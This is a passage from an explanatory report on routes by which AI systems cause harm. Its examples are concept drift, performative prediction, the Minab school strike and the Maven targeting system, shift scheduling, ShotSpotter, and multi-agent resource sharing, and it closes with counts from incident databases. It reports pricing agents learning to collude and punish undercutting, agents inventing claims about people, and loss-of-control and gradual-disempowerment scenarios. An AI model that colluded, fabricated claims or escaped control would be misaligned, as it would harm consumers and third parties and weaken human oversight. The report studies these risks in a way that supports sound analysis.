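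**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. This happened to Idaho's care budget tool when the same assessment answers came to mean a higher cost of care. To detect concept drift, someone has to compare predictions with fresh outcomes, because counting inputs or alarms doesn't reveal it. Those outcomes can take a long time to arrive. A lender that learns only after a year whether its borrowers repay will make a year's worth of loans on an outdated rule before it can detect the change.

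The categories overlap, because a change in the base rate can also change P(y|x). If cancer becomes rarer but tumours still look the same, a given shadow on a scan is less likely to be cancer.

### People respond to the prediction

Sometimes the system itself causes the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads.

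Suppose a police force publishes a prediction, θ, of how many offences it will record in a district next month, and sends patrols to match. The patrols record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the average number recorded is 10 + 0.5θ. If the force predicts 10, it records 15 on average. The prediction was too low, so the analysts retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts 15. The force then records 17.5 on average, and 18.75 after another round. The process settles at 20, with the remaining distance halving each round, because a prediction of 20 produces an average of 20.

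Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that retraining a model on the data its own predictions produced gives back the same model. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. The limit on this response depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. If ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, then ε must be smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β measures how quickly its slope changes. With squared error, as in the police example, γ/β is 1, so the response of 0.5 is below the limit.

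If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.5, the predictions go 10, 20, 30, 40 and never settle. If it is 1.2, they go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, and the steps keep growing. A real police force would eventually run out of officers, which would stop the growth, but at a level that has little to do with crime. In simulations with credit data, where applicants changed their details to get a better score, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining settled when applicants responded weakly but not when they responded strongly.

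A stable prediction can still do harm. At 20, the model's forecast matches the records on average, so an accuracy check would find no problem. But half of those offences are in the records only because the force sent patrols to look for them in response to the prediction. A second district, where the force would record 12 offences without any prediction, settles at 24, so the gap between the two districts' records doubles from 2 to 4. Residents of the second district face extra stops and arrests as a result. Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but here it feeds the effect of each prediction into the next.

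### The system moves to a new setting

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the portability trap, in which people take a tool designed for one social setting and use it in another, where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers value code they can reuse, so they strip away the details of any particular setting and keep an abstract task, such as sorting people into high and low risk. But what counts as a fair decision differs between hiring and criminal justice, and Selbst and colleagues argue that it can differ even between court jurisdictions.

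The trap can exist even when the statistics are identical in both places. Two hospitals could use the diagnostic tool from the table on the same kinds of patients, with the same base rate of 10%. At one, an alarm leads to a second scan. The other has no second scanner, so an alarm leads to surgery. The tool's 450 false alarms per 10,000 people would then cause 450 unnecessary scans at the first hospital and 450 unnecessary operations at the second. Monitoring for drift would not detect this difference, because P(x) and P(y|x) are the same at both hospitals. A buyer would have to check what staff at the new hospital do after an alarm.

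Arkansas fell partly into this trap with its home care algorithm, when it applied the results strictly against the advice of InterRAI's president.

Whether such a move counts as misuse depends on the use the provider specifies. If the instructions restrict a tool to hospitals that can do a second scan, a hospital that operates on patients straight after an alarm is misusing it, probably through carelessness. If the provider markets the tool for both kinds of hospital, the hospital is using it as intended, and the harm comes from an assumption that held in only one of the two settings.

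### The same model gets new tools, permissions or users

General-purpose models are often moved to new settings, sometimes by changing a single line in a configuration file. Suppose a company uses a model to draft replies to customers, and one draft in a thousand promises a refund that the company doesn't owe. While a clerk reads every draft, each mistake takes a few seconds to fix. Then the company lets the model send replies itself. At 20,000 messages a month, about 20 false promises go out. Later the company connects the model to the payment system, and the same mistake results in an actual refund. The error rate stayed at one in a thousand throughout, and the original test measured it correctly.

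Other dangers were missing from the original test. A model without access to files can't delete any, so testing it without that access doesn't show how often it would delete the wrong ones. New users can matter just as much. A doctor would probably spot an absurd dose in a model's answer, but a patient might take it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, build a framework around these outside conditions. It addresses loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The framework covers the deployment context (the intended use and the environment), the affordances (the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world) and the permissions (what it has authority to do with them). It leaves out the model's own abilities and tendencies because researchers don't yet understand well enough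 how these contribute. For each new affordance, Stix and colleagues want the organisation deploying the system to ask whether the task needs it and to go through every action it would make possible. The system should then get only the permissions it needs for its task, an old rule in computer security known as the principle of least privilege.

A safety test therefore covers a combination of model, tools, permissions and users, and loses some of its value when any of them changes. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical for a company that adds tools each week. It seems sensible to retest most thoroughly when a change lets the system do something irreversible, such as sending money or deleting records. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations towards broader permissions in more critical settings. They propose a framework for managing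 the risk of loss of control, but don't estimate how likely any particular loss of control is or measure how often it occurs.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the full toll at 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

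The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but satellite images show that it was later separated from the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall between the school and the naval installation appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The base remained in use, less than 100 yards away.

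The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, and a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. President Trump said in late June that he didn't think it was an American strike. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what follows about the records, the software and the missing checks therefore rests on press accounts, many of them from anonymous officials.

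In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the inquiry. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), it found that American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the main targeting database did not include the changes some analysts had noticed.

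The Los Angeles Times gave a similar account, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. According to that summary, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. An official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier and that the people who developed targets didn't know. Several news organisations reported the lost note, so it is among the better-supported claims about the inquiry.

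The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The walls, entrances and play area were all in place by then. If the date is right, the pictures already showed signs of a school, and the problem was that nobody compared them with older pictures or connected them to the target entry.

American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which contained Anthropic's Claude. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed how to do it, including which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed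 Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Accounts differ on whether AI picked out the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. Both can be true if Maven took the site from the old list and recommended it for a strike. Reports also conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer article says that it doesn't directly create targets.

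Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible if the software is set up to make those checks, but software that uses a target entry without checking it will repeat any error in the entry, and faster than a person would.

**The missing checks.** Several human checks could have caught the error:

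- When target data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with recent imagery, according to the Oman Observer article.
- An optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.
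- Reviewers normally look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked.
- The Pentagon keeps a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the list, which people already knew was out of date.

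Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays further details from Bloomberg. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Erfan openly opposes the Trump administration, but attributes these details to officials cited by Bloomberg, and they fit what Bryant said about the cuts.

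Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence against Maven. After the strike, the company gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Erfan sees this as fixing a gap that contributed to the strike. The new function suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

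### Where the context change ends and the process failure begins

At Minab, the context changed between about 2013 and 2017, when Iranians turned part of a military compound into a school. The targeting process depended on each entry describing what stood at the site. The conversion made the entry for this building outdated, which could happen without any American making a mistake.

The process failure began in 2019 at the latest, when someone inside the American intelligence system knew about the school but the organisation had no working way to get that knowledge to the people choosing targets. It arguably began earlier, since the changes were visible in public satellite images by 2017. However, nobody can continuously watch every building on a list that long, and according to the Oman Observer article, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency that kept the data. These doubts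 matter little by February 2026, because the last reviews, which existed to catch old data, either did not take place or did not work.

A second change, the faster pace of strikes, made the old error more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building. A campaign that strikes 20 targets a day would take 25 days, on average, to hit one of these buildings. A campaign that strikes 1,000 a day would hit about two on the first day, leaving far less time for anyone to notice the error. The database was no worse than before, but Maven had put it to a new use, much as a payment system does with a model that drafts letters.

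Maven may also have malfunctioned, depending on what its specification required. If the specification required Maven to flag stale data, it malfunctioned. If not, the staff who counted on a warning had misunderstood their tool, perhaps through automation bias. We don't know which, because neither the inquiry nor the specification is public. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) observe in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that public debate has centred on the narrow question of whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. On the reported facts, the mistake was in the records before any AI system used them.

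### Is every context change really somebody's failure?

A sceptic could argue that Minab proves context change is not a separate route to harm. If a system is safe only under some condition, its specification should state the condition, and someone should check that it still holds. When a change leads to harm, either the specification left something out or the monitoring failed. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames the Pentagon for the strike and discusses it alongside American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. On this view, blaming changed surroundings mainly gives careless organisations an excuse.

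The sceptic is right about Minab after 2019, but the objection fails as a general claim, partly because monitoring can't always work in time. Even if the lender in the earlier example checks its model against every repayment on the day the news arrives, it will still have made a year of bad loans. Better monitoring can shorten the delay, but it can't measure outcomes that haven't happened yet. In the police example, even immediate monitoring of accuracy would show no problem, because the prediction makes itself come true.

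Demanding a complete specification is also unrealistic, because any system depends on countless facts about its surroundings and its designers can list only those they think of. The car safety standard ISO 21448 therefore has a category for unsafe conditions that nobody has yet identified. If every omission counted in hindsight as a failure of specification, every specification would be faulty, and the label would no longer distinguish careful designers from careless ones.

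Keeping the category is also useful in practice, because an investigator who asks only whether the software met its specification and whether the staff did their jobs can find nothing wrong either before or after a change. Asking what the system depends on, and which of those things could change, leads to different precautions, such as setting an expiry date on old records, measuring the base rate again, or running a new test when a model gets access to payments. The law already requires reassessment after some kinds of change.

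The sceptic worries that context change will become an excuse. But it is the sole cause of a harm only while nobody responsible for the system knows of the change or could reasonably have found out in time. Once someone knows or could have known, the harm is also a process failure. To make this workable, an organisation has to name a person to watch each important assumption and give that person a way to stop the system. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had only a tool that didn't connect to the target database.

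## Harm from a system that does what it was built to do

A system can also cause harm from its first day in use, even if it has no fault, its reviewers are careful, nobody misuses it and its surroundings haven't changed. Its designers may have built it to do something that harms people they didn't consider. Or its output may be harmless in isolation but cause damage when it is used by a busy police force, or in a market where many other systems do the same job.

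### Shifts that ignore the people who work them

Scheduling software for a shop forecasts how many customers will come in each hour, then looks for the cheapest set of shifts that can serve them. In simplified form, it picks the schedule s that minimises W(s) + L(s), where W is the wage bill and L is the value of sales lost when too few people are at work. Suppose one schedule costs $5,000 and another costs $4,990, but the cheaper one moves six people's shifts at three days' notice. The software picks the cheaper one, and would do so even to save a single cent, because the formula doesn't include disruption to employees.

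Starbucks used Kronos software to work out from sales patterns which of its 130,000 baristas each store needed and when, according to Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014). The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) followed one barista, Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother in San Diego. She rarely knew her hours more than three days before the week began, so she kept having to find someone to look after her son. She put her degree on hold because she couldn't commit to classes. She feared that asking for steadier hours would get her fewer, so her employer was unlikely to learn of the problem from her.

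Starbucks responded the next day. According to the trade publication Fast Casual, it promised to give store managers more control over the software, to stop making people close a store at night and open it the next morning, and to post schedules at least a week ahead. The last two promises constrain the software, which can still minimise cost, but only among schedules that respect them. Posting schedules earlier has a drawback for the company, because a forecast made a week ahead is usually less accurate than one made three days ahead. A year later, the Center for Popular Democracy's *The Grind* (2015), a survey of Starbucks workers by a group that campaigns for fairer schedules, concluded that the company was not keeping its commitment to predictable hours.

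### Alerts that use up police time

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and lampposts used to detect gunfire. An algorithm identifies likely shots and locates them, and a company employee listens to the recording. If the employee confirms the gunfire, the police send officers. In Chicago, officers treated each alert as urgently as a call about an immediate threat to life. There were about 70 alerts a day, and each usually took more than three officers around 20 minutes on the scene, which added up to about 75 hours of police time a day. The alerts doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response, but not the total number of police dispatches.

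Chicago switched the system on in 12 of its 22 police districts, at different times between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used this staggered start to estimate its effect on emergency calls from the public. They compared how response times changed in a district after the switch-on with how they changed over the same period in districts without the system. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affect the whole city equally. It assumes that, without the system, response times in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. There was little sign that they were diverging in the year before the switch-on.

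For the most urgent calls between 2016 and 2022, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find a free officer, an increase of 23%. Officers arrived about two minutes later, an increase of 13%. The chance of an arrest fell by 9%, which is roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls, because only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest in the first place. In the 2026 *Journal of Human Resources* version, Topper and Ferrazares report almost identical percentages for calls unrelated to gunfire.

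Dispatch slowed by 27% on days with few officers on duty, compared with 14% on days with many. Each additional alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average dispatch time. The dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures, because officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls.

When officers are already busy, a small increase in workload can cause a proportionally larger increase in waiting times. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) doubts that the alerts could matter much. In 2024 the police received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month that no caller had also reported, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 of the most urgent calls. But in the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time that staff are busy. If officers are busy 80% of the time, the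 ratio is 4. With 5% more work, they are busy 84% of the time and the ratio is 5.25, so callers wait 31% longer. A police district is more complicated than this model, but the result fits the larger delays on days with few officers.

The accuracy of the alerts is less certain. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because shots often leave no evidence. No one has independently tested the company's claim of 97% accuracy. If many alerts were false, ShotSpotter is also an example of system failure. Correct alerts still cause delays, though, because they take officers away from other calls.

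Chicago shut the system down in September 2024, which makes it possible to check whether response times improved without it. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* gives a headline improvement of 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, but as City Journal points out, this compares spring and summer with the quieter autumn and winter. The project's other comparison, between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, shows improvements of 2.36 minutes in those areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about a minute and a quarter. That is in line with the earlier study, although falling crime may have shortened response times most in the areas with the most crime.

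SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis ignores the system's purpose of getting help to shootings that nobody reports. A city could reasonably accept slower responses to other calls in exchange for that. But Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims, so the benefit is hard to find in Chicago's figures. The council and the mayor were still arguing over a replacement in 2026, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Testing how well the microphones recognise gunfire would not have revealed the delays, but multiplying the number of alerts expected each day by the officers and minutes each one takes would at least have given a warning.

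### Popular products that mislead

A shop's search engine is supposed to put the products people want at the top. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) tested what happens when many customers want products that promote false claims. They ran 48 vaccine-related searches on Amazon every day for 15 days, without logging in, under each of five sort orders. They then labelled each product as promoting health misinformation (+1), debunking it (−1) or neither (0).

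The study used two averages to separate what Amazon selected from how it ranked the selection. The first is the plain average of the products' labels. The second averages the labels from the top down to each position, then averages those results, so products near the top count for more. Suppose the top product promotes misinformation (labeled 1), the middle one is neutral (0) and the last debunks misinformation (−1). The plain average is 0. The running averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. The ranking bias is the second average minus the first, which is 0.5 in this example.

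Products that promoted misinformation made up 10.47% of the search results, compared with 8.99% for products that debunked it. The products promoting misinformation also tended to rank higher under most sort orders. Searching for "vaccine" gave a weighted score of 0.99 out of 1 in at least one sort order, so nearly everything in the top ten was misleading. Among the recommendations on product pages, about 13% promoted misinformation and 2% debunked it.

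Amazon's ranking method is secret, so we can only infer that popularity is the cause, but the sort orders support this. Juneja and Mitra found the strongest lean towards misinformation when they sorted by customer rating. Sorting by newest arrivals favoured products that debunked misinformation, and new products have had little time to collect buyers and reviews. Some of their searches were for misleading material, such as "anti vaccine books", but they also searched for just "vaccine".

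In a second experiment, automated accounts built a week of browsing history. Accounts that clicked on misleading products were then shown more of them in their homepage recommendations. If customers click on those recommendations, the system helps create the demand it predicts, as in performative prediction. The audit measured what customers would see, not whether anyone refused a vaccine as a result.

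Pinterest had changed how its search handled questions about vaccines, and Juneja and Mitra wanted Amazon to do something similar. This is difficult because a company must then decide which topics need such changes and what is true about them, decisions it did not have to make when it ranked results by demand.

### Assistants that each serve their own user

Software can also serve each of its users well and still leave them worse off as a group. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well, so the effects have to be judged at the level of the whole system. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment shared a task, but agents that work for different people may not.

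*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents on requests from users who had to share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers sharing an order or a booking. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. Most scenarios ran 20 times in each arrangement, with up to five models.

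The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced was rebooked.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
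| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order had often paid before the message arrived.

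The code release is the clearest example of harm without a malfunction. There wasn't time for every change, and each agent did what its user asked by trying to get that user's change into the release, even if it pushed a minor change ahead of a major one. The separate agents handled the most valuable changes first in only 19% to 49% of the pairs that Paliskara and colleagues compared, while the coordinator did so in 97% to 100%.

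Other parts of the gap look more like ordinary failures. When the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that does nothing fails its own user too. In the shared orders and bookings, more than half of the team runs with the Claude models contained an invented claim about somebody. That count is uncertain, because Opus 5, one of the two models under test, judged the runs, and nobody checked its verdicts against human judgments. So the experiment shows that separate agents do worse, but it doesn't show that serving each user faithfully accounts for all of the difference.

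The remedies differed by setting. For the computing budget, adding an agent that ranked everyone's jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. In the group orders, the best simple remedy was to block payment until the agent had read its messages. All of these remedies need someone with authority over the shared space, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person where agents from different owners happen to interact.

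Another problem is that identical agents tend to make identical choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number in their instructions lowered this to 5.12, and giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. The most popular option received nearly the same total share of requests in both cases, so the gain came from a better spread within each group. Giving agents different numbers did not help another model, Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

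### Prices that rise without an agreement

The same problem can benefit the users and hurt everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimated profits for each price, given the prices in the previous round. It tried random prices, less often over time, and updated the table with the results. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

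Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is the average profit, πN the profit under normal competition and πM the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. With two firms, Δ was typically between 70% and 90%, so the programs captured most of the extra profit an illegal cartel could have earned. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This pattern suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and had not merely failed to learn how to compete.

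Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it was doubtful that real firms would ever see it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on the language model GPT-4 set prices and instructed them to earn as much as possible in the long run. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level the prices were. A company could therefore unintentionally raise its customers' prices by rewriting a prompt.

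There is some evidence from real markets too. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in pricing behaviour. A regulator who inspects one such program will find it working as designed. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between companies, and there may not be one here.

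### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category of structure extends this reasoning to whole societies. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country has little reason to fire first as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. If AI became very good at finding submarines and mobile launchers in sensor data, each side would trust its surviving weapons less and might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. The software would work as its designers intended, and the danger would come from how governments expect each other to respond.

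The structure around AI, such as competition between companies, also affects the people who build it. At Uber, competition made engineers nervous about a car that braked too often. Whether AI is changing this structure or the structure is influencing how AI gets built, no company or government can remove the pressure alone, because any that holds back loses out to rivals that carry on.

### Gradual disempowerment

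*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophic form of this risk, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even though each AI system may do what its owner wants. The argument has roughly five premises, some with much more evidence than others.

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue seem to answer less to their citizens than those that depend on taxes, though political scientists dispute how strong the effect is.
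2. **AI will replace people in most of these roles, because competition rewards whoever lets it.** The evidence covers only part of this. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that a single AI coding tool would write more than 20% of the public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by the end of 2026. That AI will do the same to nearly every kind of work is a forecast.
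3. **Institutions that need people less will serve them less.** People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would protect them for long. This is mostly conjecture. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously. On the other hand, they live among working people who expect to be pensioners one day.
4. **Losses in one area lead to losses in the others.** Wealth already buys political influence and media attention, so the separate links are familiar. Nobody has shown that they would reinforce each other strongly enough to run out of control.
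5. **The loss becomes permanent.** This is conjecture too, because nothing like it has happened. The reasoning is that people have often won back power through strikes, boycotts and revolts, which work because rulers and employers depend on them. If the first three premises are true, those methods would stop working.

One reply is that people with loyal, capable AI assistants would see the danger and ask for help in stopping it. Worse Together casts some doubt on this because it found that agents that each worked for one user did badly at protecting what the users shared, although fairly simple rules often closed the gap. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether societies can still make such rules while their influence is shrinking. The early premises are plausible enough to justify watching for the trend, but there is too little evidence to put a probability on the outcome.

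### Whether to blame the institution

Starbucks wanted low wage costs before it had Kronos, and Chicago was short of police officers before it had ShotSpotter. This could suggest that institutions cause these harms and AI is incidental, and the Starbucks case partly supports that view. Fast Casual mentions both the software and pressure on managers to keep staffing costs low, and the Center for Popular Democracy puts most of the blame on that pressure. Hoffmann likewise concludes that how people design, deploy and govern a system predicts harm better than how capable it is.

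But the system and the institution using it can both contribute to a harm. Topper and Ferrazares compared districts of the same police force with and without ShotSpotter, so the force-wide shortage of officers can't explain the difference between them. The shortage does explain why ShotSpotter did more damage on some days than on others. Chicago could have shortened the delays by hiring officers or by cutting the number of alerts. At Starbucks, a manager scheduling by hand could also have given people bad hours, but could hardly have recalculated everyone's shifts whenever the sales forecast changed. Software made it practical to apply an old policy in much finer detail. In gradual disempowerment, the institutions do nearly all of the harm, and AI contributes by removing their reason to hold back.

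### Whether the category is too wide to use

This category is too broad to guide action as a whole, since it covers shift schedules, vaccine books, petrol prices and the fate of humanity. The separate mechanisms are more useful because each gives people something to check before deployment. The buyer of a scheduling tool can list the people it affects and see whose harms the objective leaves out. A police force can calculate how much staff time alerts will take at full volume. A shop can inspect its rankings on topics where a false answer is dangerous, and the maker of an AI assistant can test many copies working for different users.

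Hoffmann recommends formal impact assessments for this purpose that include the people affected. Navarro could have explained within minutes what three days' notice does to a single parent. But companies have little motive to do these assessments well, since the harm falls on outsiders and companies rarely disclose the harm their products do to society. If companies can skip the assessments or keep them private, the process will probably miss the cases that matter most.

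The objection largely holds for gradual disempowerment. No company can test a product for its contribution to humanity's loss of influence, because any one product would contribute very little. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making still depends on people, and strengthening the ways people can intervene. Governments could start measuring now, but nobody yet knows which results would justify action.

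## What incident records show about each cause of harm

Nobody keeps a complete record of the harm that AI causes. The closest substitutes are three public collections that draw mostly on news reports. Editors review the cases in the AI Incident Database, which supplied Hoffmann's examples, and in the AIAAIC Repository, which journalists helped to build. The OECD runs a monitor in which software groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards. Researchers have used these collections to count how often each kind of cause appears, but their categories match the routes to harm only roughly, and their results differ a great deal.

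### What the counts found

Hoffmann drew 200 incidents at random from the AI Incident Database and assigned each one or more mechanisms. AI failure played a part in 89 of them, or 45%, well above the count for any other mechanism. In a sample this size, chance could shift that share by about 7 percentage points either way. For 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

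Some of the 89 incidents may not be system failures in the strict sense, because Hoffmann counts errors, biased output and declining performance even if the specification allowed them. News stories seldom include the specification, so anyone classifying incidents from them would struggle to apply the strict definition.

Misuse is far more prominent among incidents with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers all 499 such incidents in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and two of the researchers classified the cases by hand. There was a problem with how people used the system in 301 incidents, and 198 of the 499 involved malicious use. Many of these relied on deepfakes, which people used to impersonate others, spread political lies, run scams or depict someone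 sexually without consent. Technical faults from the model's development appeared in 118 incidents, including 56 in which a model presented false information as fact.

Another 23 incidents involved what Li and colleagues call improper use, where someone relies on AI for professional work without checking it properly. The typical example is lawyers citing invented court cases in their filings. Of the figures published in the three studies, this is the closest to a separate count of process failure.

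Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. False information caused most of the harm to users. A user can stop relying on a chatbot that makes things up, but the subject of a deepfake cannot opt out, and the person who made it bears little of the risk. Testing a model for accuracy would therefore protect its users much more than it would protect others.

Many of the AI systems in these incidents had no technical fault, although Li and colleagues call all the causes "failure modes". In 86 incidents, the problem was how developers had gathered training data, for instance by copying people's work or personal information without consent. In 80, people objected to the use of AI where they expected human work, as when AI images replaced those of human artists. Each group makes up about a sixth of the incidents. Some magazines received so many AI-written submissions that they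 closed their online portals, although each text may have been exactly what its user asked for.

The figures may include some harm that never happened, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report didn't say how a case ended. For example, one woman had her dog put down after a chatbot persuaded her to, and they classified the case as if the decision had been wrong.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. It combined all three collections and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each incident, placing 43% under malicious actors and misuse and only 13% under AI safety, failures and limitations.

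Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI goes on to cause. They therefore narrowed the set to 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, both before and after the incident. They also recorded where each harm first arose, and give figures for all but seven of these incidents:

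- 1,107 (58%) arose in the system's own output or behaviour.
- 472 (25%) arose in the way people used or encountered it.
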